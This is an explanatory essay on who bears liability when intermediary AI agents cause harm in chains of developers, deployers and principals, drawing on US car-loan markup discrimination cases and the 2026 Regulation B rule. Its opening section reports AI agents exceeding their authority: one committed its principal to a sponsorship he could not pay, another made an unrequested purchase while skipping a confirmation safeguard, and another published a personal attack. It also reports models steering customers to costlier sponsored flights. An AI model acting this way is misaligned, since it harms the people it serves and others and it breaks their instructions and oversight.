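# Who answers when an intermediary AI agent causes harm in a chain of several parties

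## The parties in a chain and the ways an intermediary adds harm

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as quoting, buying or negotiating, towards a goal someone has set. It can send an offer, read the reply and accept a price, whereas an ordinary chatbot can draft the offer and leave a person to send it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, written instructions, a memory, and tools that let the model write to a database or make a payment.

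Companies already use such software to bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor supply contracts with thousands of suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Agents bargained for both buyers and sellers, and they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without anyone approving the deals first.

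An intermediary AI agent stands between the party it acts for and the party it deals with, and it has some discretion over what passes between them. Often one company built the model, another configured the agent, and a third supplies the services it uses. When a deal goes wrong, each company may have contributed, and the person who lost money may have heard of only one of them.

The law has long dealt with human intermediaries. In law, an agent is a person or company that has agreed to act for another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a standard description of this relationship as "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and outsiders. Calling an AI system an agent does not make it an agent in law, and whether it could be one is a separate dispute.

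### Who is in the chain

The principal is the person or company an agent acts for, and the counterparty is the person or company on the other side of the dealing. The developer makes the AI model, and the deployer configures an AI agent around that model and puts it to work. Tool suppliers provide the outside services the agent uses, such as a payment system or a credit database. The user is the person who types in the task.

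The user and the principal are often, but not always, the same person. A traveller who questions an airline's chatbot is its user, but the chatbot acts for the airline, so the airline is the principal and the traveller is the counterparty. One company can also fill several roles, such as when it deploys an agent on its own model. Regulators are still adjusting the labels. Singapore published its framework in January 2026, and IMDA had issued version 1.5 by May. According to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), one change was to distinguish the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers or app developers.

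A delegation chain is a series of hand-offs in which each party or agent passes part of a task to the next. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as both dividing a task and assigning authority and responsibility for each part. An earlier paper from the same Google DeepMind group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple example. An AI agent has to produce a financial report. It has a second agent find company filings, a third extract the revenue figures and a fourth analyse the trend, then writes the summary itself. The last three are sub-agents, meaning agents appointed by another agent to do part of its task. If the third agent got a revenue figure wrong, the error would pass through the fourth agent's analysis into the summary.

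Those four agents might all belong to one company. On a law journal's blog, Srinivasan considers a harder case, in which Company X's agent hands off to Company Y's, which calls on Company Z's. The first agent picks the next while running, so no person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

### Five ways harm enters in the middle

The first way an intermediary agent adds harm is by using its discretion badly, making a poor choice that its instructions and limits allow. For example, an agent with $1,000 to spend might pay $700 for a machine that lists at $600. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found buying agents that paid more than the retail price, often when their budgets were generous. In Anthropic's experiment, a larger model sold one employee's broken folding bike for $65, while a smaller model sold the same bike to the same buyer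 for $38. Yet participants rated the deals almost equally fair whichever model had made them, so a principal can lose money this way and never complain.

Misreading an instruction is a different failure, because the agent carries out a task that nobody set. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a case in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices and it reportedly bought groceries for $31.43. The agent also skipped a safeguard requiring the user to confirm the purchase, so the case partly belongs to the next kind of failure.

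An agent exceeds its authority when it pursues the right goal by taking a step outside its permission. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland and, against his instructions, committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats arranging access to Davos as within the agent's task and taking on a major payment as outside it. The principal may still be legally bound when an agent oversteps, if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had authority.

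A conflict of interest arises when whoever runs the agent gains from an outcome that is worse for the person relying on it. For example, a travel company's agent might recommend a more expensive flight because the company earns a commission on it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this on 23 language models. They asked each model to favour sponsoring airlines, but as a suggestion it could decline. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, and 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time.

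In the same experiment, the models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time on average, and to poorer customers 49% of the time. They inferred status only from clues in the customer's message, and nobody had told them to treat customers differently. The difference worked against richer customers in this case, and developers have since released newer models. But if a customer's apparent status can change a model's recommendations without any instruction, it might also change the prices set by an agent that quotes loans.

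An intermediary can also add harm by handing a task to an unsuitable sub-agent. For example, a purchasing agent might pass a shipment of medicines to a booking agent that cannot check for refrigeration. Tomašev and colleagues expect such mistakes because people make them in aviation and medicine, when senior staff wrongly assume what a junior knows and the junior does not object. A capable AI agent may likewise overrate a sub-agent, and the sub-agent, trained to follow instructions, may accept a job it should refuse. This argument rests on analogy and has less direct evidence than the flight experiment provides for conflicts of interest. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, describes an agent that hands sourcing to a broker agent, which hands the booking to a carrier agent. The breach happens three links down, leaving the customer with no seller of record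 to complain to and no procedure for a dispute.

### Who gets hurt

Heyneman was the principal, and the loss fell mainly on him. The organisers, his counterparty, had a smaller grievance because they had negotiated a sponsorship that nobody could pay for. Other harms affect people who never agreed to deal with anyone in the chain. Yao recounts a February 2026 report in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it wide freedom to blog and reportedly did not review the post.

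The route to redress depends on which of these people seeks it. A principal chose the agent and usually has a contract with whoever supplied it. A counterparty may have a contract with the principal but seldom has one with the developer. A stranger has no contract with any of them and must rely on the general law. Not every loss is a legal wrong, however. In *Project Deal*, sellers with the larger model got an average of $24.18 from buyers with the smaller one, against $18.63 from buyers who also had the larger one. The buyers with the smaller model did worse, but a hard bargain by itself gives them no claim against the seller.

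### Cause, blame and liability

What went wrong technically, who deserves blame and who must pay are separate questions, and the answers can involve different parties. Wu and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund policy that did not exist, which the airline eventually had to honour. The technical cause was a false statement generated by software, and perhaps no employee deserved much blame for it, but the airline still had to pay.

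Finding the technical cause means tracing which component's output led to the outcome, and records can be misleading. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), Agent A passes a task to Agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task or that the software selected the add-on while running, so B appears to be the cause because it acted last.

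Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done, so it can differ from legal liability. The clearest example is what Tomašev and colleagues, borrowing a term, call a moral crumple zone: a company puts a human expert into the chain who has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there merely to absorb liability. That person may have to pay without having done anything blameworthy. The law can also rule out a technical explanation as a defense. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Yao points out, however, the statute does not specify how to allocate responsibility among the remaining parties.

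Legal liability comes in several kinds. Under fault liability, a party pays because it failed to take reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, a party pays for someone else's wrong because of the relationship between them, regardless of its own care. The standard case is an employer answering for an employee, where the test is "control over the manner of the work" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Under strict liability, a party pays because its product or activity caused the harm, however careful it was. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that US courts usually apply strict liability to products and fault liability to services.

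### An invented loan chain

In this invented example, a lender will fund $20,000 loans over 60 months at 5%. Car lenders call this the buy rate, the lowest interest rate they will accept for a loan given the borrower's credit risk. A broker finds the borrowers and deals with them through an AI agent built on a developer's model. The agent may add a markup, extra interest above the buy rate, and the broker keeps part of it. Borrowers in groups A and B have the same credit risk but differ in, say, ethnicity. Group A pays 6.00% and group B pays 6.29%.

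The monthly payment on a loan of this type follows from a standard formula:

M = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

P is the amount borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate divided by twelve, and n is the number of monthly payments. For group A, r is 0.005, so P × r is $100, the bottom of the fraction is 0.2586, and the payment is $386.66.

| Loan | Yearly rate | Monthly payment | Cost of the markup over 60 months |
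|---|---|---|---|
| At the buy rate | 5.00% | $377.42 | none |
| Group A | 6.00% | $386.66 | about $554 |
| Group B | 6.29% | $389.36 | about $716 |

Each group B borrower therefore pays about $2.70 a month more than a group A borrower, or $162 over the loan. For 500 group B borrowers, the difference comes to about $81,000 if everyone keeps the loan to the end. The whole markup costs those 500 people about $358,000, but they would have paid most of that in group A too. The pattern appears when someone compares hundreds of loans, so a borrower who sees only her own has little chance of spotting the extra $2.70 a month.

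The broker is the deployer, the AI agent acts for the broker, and the borrowers are counterparties. Whether the broker in turn acts for the lender depends on their arrangement, and the lender has an obvious reason to deny it. The loan papers would not settle who should answer either, because the same 6.29% could have arisen in any of these ways:

- The agent stayed within the markup it was free to add, and asked more of borrowers who haggled less.
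- The broker told it to charge for the work each application took, and it counted a borrower's questions as work.
- Its instructions mentioned the broker's share of the markup, and it steered trusting borrowers to the dearer offer.
- The broker had capped the markup at one percentage point, and the agent went to 1.29.
- It passed the pricing to a sub-agent built for a different kind of loan.

US lenders have already had to answer for markups that car dealers chose, so the first step is to examine those cases and how well they apply to software. The second is to establish where the harm entered the chain. After that, we can ask whether a principal answers without being at fault, whether it chose, instructed or supervised its agent badly, and whether the developer or another supplier also answers. If more than one of them does, the $81,000 has to be divided among them. The lender, the broker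 and the developer can then write the answer into their contracts before the next loan.

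## How lenders were made to answer for car dealers' loan markups

Most people in the United States who borrow to buy a car arrange the loan at the dealership, with a lender they never meet. This is called indirect lending, and it accounted for about 80% of car loans in the mid-2000s, according to *Imperfect Competition in Auto Lending* (Cohen, 2006). Much like the broker in the invented loan chain, the dealer works with the borrower and has some say over the interest rate, while the lender provides the money.

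### How the markup works

Once the buyer has chosen a car, the dealership's finance manager takes a credit application and sends it to one or more lenders. An interested lender scores the application and quotes an interest rate, called the buy rate, to the dealer but not to the buyer. The dealer adds a markup, within any cap the lender has set, and presents the total to the buyer as a single interest rate. The buyer signs a loan contract with the dealer, who immediately transfers it to the lender. The buyer then owes the money to the lender.

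Addie Coleman bought a car this way in Tennessee in 1995. GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors, set her buy rate at 18.25%, and the dealer raised it to 20.75%. Those figures come from *Coleman v. General Motors Acceptance Corp*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the lawsuit she later brought.

Cohen reports that dealers usually kept about 75% of the markup and lenders held the rest, partly as a reserve in case the borrower repaid early. A dealer who added no markup got a flat fee of about $125 instead. On the invented group B loan, where the markup costs the borrower $716, a broker on those terms would keep about $537. The buy rate already covered credit risk, and the lender took the loss if the borrower stopped paying, so the dealer's share was not compensation for that risk.

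Cohen describes the dealer as an agent of both sides, because borrowers rely on it to find them a good rate and lenders rely on it to bring them customers. He uses "agent" in the economic sense, so a dealer could fit his description without being either side's legal agent. A former finance manager who testified for borrowers said that dealers discouraged buyers from shopping around by posing as "the ally of the customer". Buyers could not tell from the paperwork that the dealer controlled the rate. Lenders competed for dealers' business partly by allowing larger markups, so competition between lenders did little to lower the rates borrowers paid.

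### What the lenders' records showed

Borrowers who sued these lenders hired Cohen, an economist at Vanderbilt University, as an expert witness. Court orders gave him access to more than 20 million customer records. He analysed 1.1 million loans from Nissan's finance arm, dating from 1993 to 2000. Among borrowers whose race he could identify, mainly through driver's licence records, he found that dealers had marked up about 51.5% of loans, by $1,058 on average. He found a racial gap in markups at each of the five lenders for which he published detailed figures.

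| Lender | Loans with a markup | Average markup, Black borrowers | Average markup, white borrowers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 51.5% | $970 | $462 | $508 |
| GMAC | 30.3% | $656 | $244 | $412 |
| Primus (owned by Ford) | 44.4% | $862 | $475 | $387 |
| Ford | 32.9% | $684 | $337 | $347 |
| Honda | 24.6% | $557 | $227 | $330 |

These averages count a loan without a markup as zero, and they assume that borrowers keep their loans to the end. They also don't show how unevenly customers bore the cost. At GMAC, the 5% of customers with the largest markups paid 41.8% of all the markup money. At Ford, Black customers made up 11.6% of those whose race Cohen could identify but had 191 of the 500 largest markups.

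The lenders' experts proposed other explanations for the gap. One was that some applications take a dealer more work. Cohen could check this because Nissan's records showed how often a dealer had gone back to the lender for approval. Among loans that needed no second attempt, Black borrowers still paid $943 in markup on average, against $425 for white borrowers. Another explanation was that buyers who paid more for the loan had paid less for the car. But Honda's records showed that dealers who made more on the car also tended to charge a higher markup.

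The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. In Maryland, Black borrowers with Nissan loans paid $792 more in markup than white borrowers. The difference fell to $645 when Cohen adjusted for the size and length of the loans, and to $246 when he also adjusted for credit tier, the individual dealer and several other factors. Much of the second drop came from comparing borrowers at the same dealer.

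The two sides disagreed about whether that comparison was fair. An expert for Nissan's lender argued for analysing each dealer separately and reported no significant gap, but some of her tests used as few as 34 loans, too few to detect any but a large gap. The plaintiffs replied that the lender's policy applied to every dealer. If Black buyers more often end up at dealers who charge everyone more, a test within each dealer will miss the difference, even though those buyers pay more.

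### The private suits, 1998 to 2007

The first two suits began in Tennessee in 1998, one against Nissan's lender and the other, in Coleman's name, against GMAC. Both relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans racial discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. Coleman claimed disparate impact, meaning that a policy neutral on its face harmed a protected group. She did not have to prove intent to discriminate, but she had to identify the policy and show with statistics that it caused the gap. The lender could then defend the policy as serving a legitimate business need.

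In 2000, Judge Aleta Trauger let *Coleman v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (GMAC) proceed as a class action on behalf of more than 10,000 Black borrowers in Tennessee. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2002. It held that this type of class, which exists mainly to make a defendant change its conduct, could not recover compensation. The plaintiffs then proposed a national class that sought only changes to GMAC's practices, and Trauger approved it.

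GMAC settled in 2004. The Clearinghouse records that the company agreed to limit markups and spend $1.6 million on educating consumers about credit. GMAC also had to disclose in its contract forms that the rate might be negotiable and that the dealer might receive part of the finance charge. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2023), whose lawyers worked on several of these cases, GMAC paid the class no compensation, although borrowers could still sue individually. The class's lawyers received $9 million in fees. By the time of the settlement, the plaintiffs had dropped their claims against the dealer who chose Coleman's markup, leaving GMAC as the only defendant.

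Cohen reports that by 2006, six carmakers' lenders and five banks had settled on similar terms, capping the markup at between 1.75 and 2.5 percentage points. Only Toyota's settlement included cash for existing borrowers, which he valued at $63.6 million. He estimated that GMAC's cap would save minority customers $114 million and white customers $139 million over three years, provided that dealers did not move their business to lenders with looser limits. All the caps were due to expire by 2012, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Racial Disparities in Auto Lending* (2010).

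Only the case against Primus, a lender owned by Ford, produced a ruling on whether the markups broke the law. A Texas dealer who testified for the defence said his markups did not depend on a buyer's creditworthiness or the time he spent arranging the loan. In March 2005 Judge Trauger said that "the plaintiffs have proved their case". Three months later, F&I and Showroom's *Judge Could Ban Markups on Interest Rates* (2005) reported her view that only an end to markups could guarantee there was no bias. She hinted that she might ban them if mediation failed. Primus then settled, so she never imposed a ban.

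### Two ways to hold the lender liable

Lenders' obvious defence to these suits was that the dealer had set the price. Plaintiffs could get around it in two ways, which require different proof.

A lender may be liable for its own policy of letting dealers choose the markup and paying them more when they choose a higher one. The borrower does not have to prove that the dealer was the lender's agent, or that the lender knew what any particular dealer was doing. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), the rules that put the Act into effect, defines a creditor as someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, "including setting the terms of the credit". A company that takes over a loan contract from a dealer is also a creditor if it takes part in the decision. A lender that sets the buy rate, caps the markup and decides which contracts to buy meets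 this definition.

A lender may also be liable for the dealer's violation, since the dealer can be a creditor too. Under Regulation B, one creditor is liable for another's violation only if it "knew or had reasonable notice of the act, policy, or practice" before it became involved in the transaction. Suppose the broker in the loan chain told its AI agent to charge group B more. On this ground, the lender would be liable only if it knew or had reasonable notice of that practice before it took on the loans.

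Lenders tried to use the notice clause as a defence to both kinds of claim. Nissan's lender argued that only the dealer could be liable unless the lender had known of the discrimination in advance. The Department of Justice filed a brief opposing this argument, saying that the clause covers only another creditor's violation. It gave the example of a hypothetical lender that quoted higher buy rates to dealers in minority neighbourhoods. A dealer who passed on those rates would need the clause's protection, but the lender could not claim it, because the policy was the lender's own.

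The Department argued that even if the clause did apply, Nissan's lender had reason to know. One of its senior executives had acknowledged that pricing by personal judgement could lead to bias. The lender had also set the permitted range of rates, approved each loan and shared the proceeds. It could have given dealers guidelines or checked its own loans for racial gaps. These were one side's arguments, and the case settled before trial.

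Trauger's 2000 ruling is better evidence of how a court saw the matter. GMAC asked her to decide in its favour without a trial, and she refused on both kinds of claim. GMAC conceded that it was a creditor but argued that there was no specific policy to challenge. She found that setting a minimum rate and authorising dealers to add to it was specific enough. GMAC also argued that disparate impact could not apply where individual dealers used their discretion. She rejected that too, relying on a 1988 Supreme Court employment case that had allowed workers to challenge subjective decisions as well as standardised tests.

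GMAC also argued that the dealer had set Coleman's rate two days before GMAC received her application. Trauger found this "completely without merit" because the dealer had used GMAC's form and stayed within GMAC's markup policy. These rulings concerned only whether the case could go to trial, and she did not find that GMAC had discriminated.

Trauger left open whether the dealer was GMAC's agent. GMAC cited many cases in which courts had found that dealers were not agents of the finance companies. Coleman's lawyers pointed out that GMAC supplied forms, trained dealers in sales techniques and lent them temporary staff. Trauger thought this was enough evidence of control for a trial, but the case settled first.

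She also wrote in a footnote that GMAC could not escape liability by delegating parts of the transaction to dealers. Housing law already had such a rule, known as a non-delegable duty, under which a company remains responsible if work it delegates is done unlawfully. Yet in 2003 she dismissed the claims that GMAC was vicariously liable under that doctrine. The Clearinghouse, working from the court's docket, gives no reason. The case therefore supports the claim about the lender's own policy more firmly than the idea that a lender is automatically liable for whatever its dealers do.

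### The Ally order

In December 2013 the Department of Justice and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced a settlement with Ally, formerly GMAC, which they called the largest auto loan discrimination settlement to date. The Bureau had taken over enforcement of the Act against lenders in 2011. According to its *Consent Order* (2013), Ally bought loan contracts from over 12,000 dealers. Ally let them add up to 250 basis points (2.5 percentage points) to the buy rate on loans of up to 60 months. The cap was 200 basis points on longer loans and for borrowers with the weakest credit scores.

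The agencies analysed more than 800,000 of Ally's contracts. They estimated each borrower's race or national origin from names and addresses, a method others have disputed, and compared minority borrowers' markups with those of similar white borrowers.

| Borrowers | Average gap in markup | Number who paid above the white average | Average extra interest each owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 29 basis points | about 100,000 | over $300 |
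| Hispanic | 20 basis points | about 125,000 | over $200 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 22 basis points | about 10,000 | over $200 |

The gap in the invented loan chain is also 29 basis points, but it costs each group B borrower only $162. The amounts differ partly because Ally's dollar figures cover only the borrowers who paid more than the white average, while its 29-point gap is an average across all African-American borrowers.

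Ally consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order therefore shows what the regulators concluded and what Ally was willing to accept, but no court tested the evidence at trial.

The Bureau attributed the gaps to Ally's own policy of allowing markups and paying dealers out of them, and it named no dealer as having discriminated. It found that Ally was a creditor because it set the buy rate and influenced the final terms by indicating which contracts it would buy. Ally had not monitored its loans for discrimination, and for most of the period it had not given its dealers comprehensive fair-lending training. *Prepared Remarks of Director Richard Cordray on the Ally Enforcement Action* says that the Bureau did not allege intent and that intent made "no practical difference" to the harm.

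The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a practical reason to pursue the lender. Congress had put most car dealers outside the Bureau's direct authority, as Gillis explains in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination* (2025). Consumer advocates had campaigned against that exemption in 2010. The Bureau's own version of the credit rules, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), kept the substance of the Federal Reserve's text, but the Bureau could not apply it to those dealers. It could therefore reach Ally but not most of the people who had chosen the markups. Ally was also better placed than any one dealer to see a pattern across all 12,000 dealers.

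Ally had to put $80 million into a fund for borrowers, about $340 for each of the 235,000 people the agencies counted. It also paid an $18 million penalty. The order barred Ally from recovering the penalty from an insurer or anyone else, but that ban did not cover the $80 million. The dealers were not parties to the order and paid nothing under it.

In guidance published that March, the Bureau had warned lenders that it would hold them accountable for such pricing. Congress repealed the guidance in 2018, and both the repeal and a 2026 rule affect how much of the precedent still applies.

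### What Ally had to change

The order gave Ally a choice between watching its dealers closely and taking away their discretion. If it kept markups, it had to do the following:

- keep its caps no higher than they already were
- send all dealers regular notices explaining the law and their duty to price loans without discrimination
- test each dealer's loans every quarter for racial and ethnic gaps, and test the whole portfolio every quarter and every year
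- correct dealers whose loans showed a gap, if necessary by restricting or removing their discretion or by refusing to deal with them
- repay affected borrowers within 60 days of finding a significant gap at a single dealer, and once a year if the gap across the portfolio reached an agreed target

Testing a single dealer can show whether it treats its own customers unequally. Testing the whole portfolio can also detect a gap that arises because some groups borrow from dealers who charge everyone more, the point on which Cohen and Nissan's expert disagreed. Ally had to use the agencies' statistical method for the portfolio test unless the agencies agreed to a change, so it could not remove a gap by choosing different controls.

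Alternatively, Ally could propose paying dealers in a way that left them no discretion over the rate. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *CFPB and DOJ Order Ally to Pay $80 Million to Consumers*, this would end Ally's duty to monitor markups. Once the agencies accepted the plan, Ally could stop the testing and the yearly repayments, but would still have to send the notices.

Caps alone would probably not have ended the racial gaps in markups. When Ford's lender introduced a cap of three percentage points in November 2002, the average difference between Black and white borrowers fell from $418 to $192, according to Cohen. The cap removed the most extreme markups, but dealers could still charge borrowers different amounts below it. Ally's caps were already lower, and the agencies still found gaps.

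### Why Nissan's lender could not drop markups alone

Flat pay would have removed the dealer's reason to raise the rate, and Nissan's lender had tried it two decades earlier. In November 1992 the lender introduced Customer First Financing, which always charged car buyers the buy rate, with no dealer markup. It paid dealers according to the borrower's credit tier and the size and length of the loan, with extra for dealers who brought in a lot of business. The lender had a commercial motive, having found that loans with higher markups defaulted more often.

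Dealers rejected the programme, and Nissan's lender suffered "an immediate and significant loss of business". Dealers could take their customers to lenders that still allowed markups. Buyers could not favour Nissan's lender for its lower rates, because they did not know about the change or the markups they were avoiding.

This account comes from John French, the Nissan executive who designed the programme. He gave it in 2002, while his company was defending its markups in court, and it helped the company argue that it had no alternative. Cohen, who was on the other side of that case, accepted it anyway, and it fits the way the market worked. But Cohen thought a lender might have done better by advertising its lower rates to buyers or paying dealers a bonus for bringing it a larger share of their loans.

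A milder change may have been easier for one lender to make alone. GMAC capped its markups at four percentage points in August 2001, well before it settled. Cohen found that, if anything, General Motors' share of new-car sales rose afterwards. But many other things affect car sales, and that share does not show whether GMAC lost loans to rivals.

If one lender gives up markups while its competitors keep them, dealers can avoid the new rule by sending their customers to those competitors. The private suits reduced this problem because the companies sued included nine of the ten largest car lenders and accounted for more than 70% of lending by the top 50. An order against Ally alone could not have the same effect, which may be one reason the agencies let Ally keep markups if it monitored them.

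### Honda, Fifth Third and Toyota

The Bureau later took similar action against three more lenders. Gillis reports that, in a July 2015 order, the Bureau found that Honda's dealers charged Black borrowers 36 basis points more in markup than similar white borrowers. At Fifth Third Bank, two months later, the gap was 35 basis points for Black borrowers and 36 for Hispanic borrowers. In Toyota's February 2016 order, it was 27 for Black borrowers and 18 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. Most of these gaps are about as large as Ally's or larger. Finding gaps at four lenders suggests that the cause was a shared way of paying dealers, although any flaw in how the Bureau estimated race could have affected all four results.

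The Federal Trade Commission later sued dealers directly. In 2020 it alleged that a dealership, Liberty Chevrolet, had told its salespeople to charge Black and Hispanic customers higher markups. In a 2022 case, the dealer group Passport had to agree either to add no markup or to add the same number of basis points to every ordinary loan. So a lender's liability for its policy does not protect the dealer who sets the price.

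Gillis points out that the orders against the lenders can be read in two ways. On one reading, only credit risk can justify a racial gap in loan prices, so charging people more because they are willing to pay more is unlawful whenever it produces such a gap. On the other, the regulators were worried that dealers were using their discretion to treat customers differently by race, so a neutral pricing rule that produced the same gap might be lawful. In the Ally order, the regulators found that the company's policy served no legitimate business need, but they did not explain what would have counted as one.

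## What the car-loan cases still support, and how far they fit AI agents

The car-loan cases carry less legal weight than the sums involved suggest. Nearly all of them settled, and a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. Judge Trauger's rulings came from a single trial court, and other courts are free to disagree with them. The cases are better evidence of what regulators demanded than of what courts would have held. Congress and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have since withdrawn much of what regulators sought.

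Congress acted first, cancelling the Bureau's 2013 guidance to lenders on dealer markups. In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That statute lets Congress cancel an agency's rules by simple majority votes. Both houses voted to disapprove the guidance, and President Trump signed the resolution in May 2018. The Bureau cannot reissue it in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. But the resolution did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the guidance had only interpreted, so a borrower could still bring the kind of claim that Addie Coleman had brought.

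### The 2026 rule against proof by effects

The Bureau itself went further in its final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had recognised it since 1977 as the "effects test". On the Bureau's new reading, a practice that is neutral on its face breaks the Act only if it stands in for race or another protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that ground. Under this reading, comparing group A's and group B's rates in the invented loan chain would no longer be enough to prove a violation.

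The dispute is about the wording of the Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing statutes, partly because those statutes also contain phrases about results. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Bureau found no such phrase in the credit statute. It criticised the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original rule, for relying only on congressional reports from the 1970s.

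Opponents have a good reply, which is that the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision also accepted disparate-impact claims under a second housing provision, on home loans, that contains no phrase about results. The Bureau answered that this provision sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims existed, and that the credit statute has nothing similar. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. Two appeals courts accepted them without analysing the text, and two others assumed that they were available.

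Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that test lending models for bias sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the Bureau. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. Neither court had ruled by early December.

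Borrowers can still claim disparate impact under the Act without waiting for those rulings. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a borrower can ask the court to reject the Bureau's reading. The lender would then have a second defence, because the Act protects a creditor that acted in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Loans made while the 2026 rule is in force may therefore be hard to challenge on this ground.

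### What borrowers and regulators can still use

Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, and the Federal Trade Commission's cases against dealers show what evidence of it can look like. In its 2020 case against Liberty Chevrolet (trading as Bronx Honda), the Commission alleged that the dealership told staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers more and warned them not to try the same with white customers. The dealership paid $1.5 million. In the 2022 case against Passport, the Commission also relied on figures, alleging that Black borrowers paid about 28 basis points more in markup than white borrowers. Passport paid $3.38 million. The Commission had authority over dealers, so it did not need to ask whether a lender should answer for them.

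A broker who gave an AI agent an instruction like the one alleged at Liberty would probably leave a written record. Proof is harder when nobody gave the instruction. Suppose the agent guesses a borrower's ethnicity from her surname and quotes her a higher rate because of it. The broker didn't intend this, and courts have no settled way of attributing intent to software. The borrower could argue that the Bureau's test for neutral practices doesn't apply because a price based on ethnicity isn't neutral, but that argument is untested.

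The Bureau's official commentary on the rule does not resolve the problem. It assumes that credit-scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", and it identifies a risk of unequal treatment when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. An AI agent that bargains over a rate has features of both cases, because it is software that exercises discretion.

State law offers another route. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute. Some states accept disparate-impact claims over car and personal loans, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that New York is one of them. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary for lenders, warns that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may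 still impose disparate-impact liability. The Fair Housing Act would not help someone with a car loan, so a group B borrower's chances may depend on the state she lives in.

Massachusetts has already used state law against a lender over its software. In July 2025 Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's claims that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had failed to test for this. The case resembles Ally's in that the state faulted the lender for not looking for a pattern. Like Ally's, it was settled, so no court tested the claim.

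The law on unfair practices requires no proof of intent. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A loss of $162 is small, but the Commission can treat small losses as substantial when many people suffer them. A borrower who cannot see the markup can hardly avoid it. In Passport's case, the Commission alleged that the discrimination was both an unfair practice and a breach of the credit statute.

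This substitute is uncertain, however. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas struck down the Bureau's attempt to use a similar power of its own to have examiners treat discrimination as an unfair practice. The Commission's statute does not cover banks, and it gives private borrowers no right to sue, though many state equivalents do. Federal agencies are also unlikely for now to use unfairness to revive proof by effects, because a 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

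### *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* and suing as a group

Borrowers who have valid claims may still be unable to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a group of employees sued on behalf of about 1.5 million women who had worked for Walmart. They alleged that the company let local managers decide pay and promotion, and that the managers favoured men. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the women could not sue as a class.

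Members of a class must share a question whose answer would help resolve all their claims at once. The majority held that leaving decisions to local managers did not create such a question, because it was "a policy against having uniform employment practices". The Court still accepted its 1988 decision, on which Trauger had relied, that an employer may be liable for letting managers use their judgement. But each manager might have had different reasons, so to sue together the women needed "some glue holding the alleged reasons for all those decisions together".

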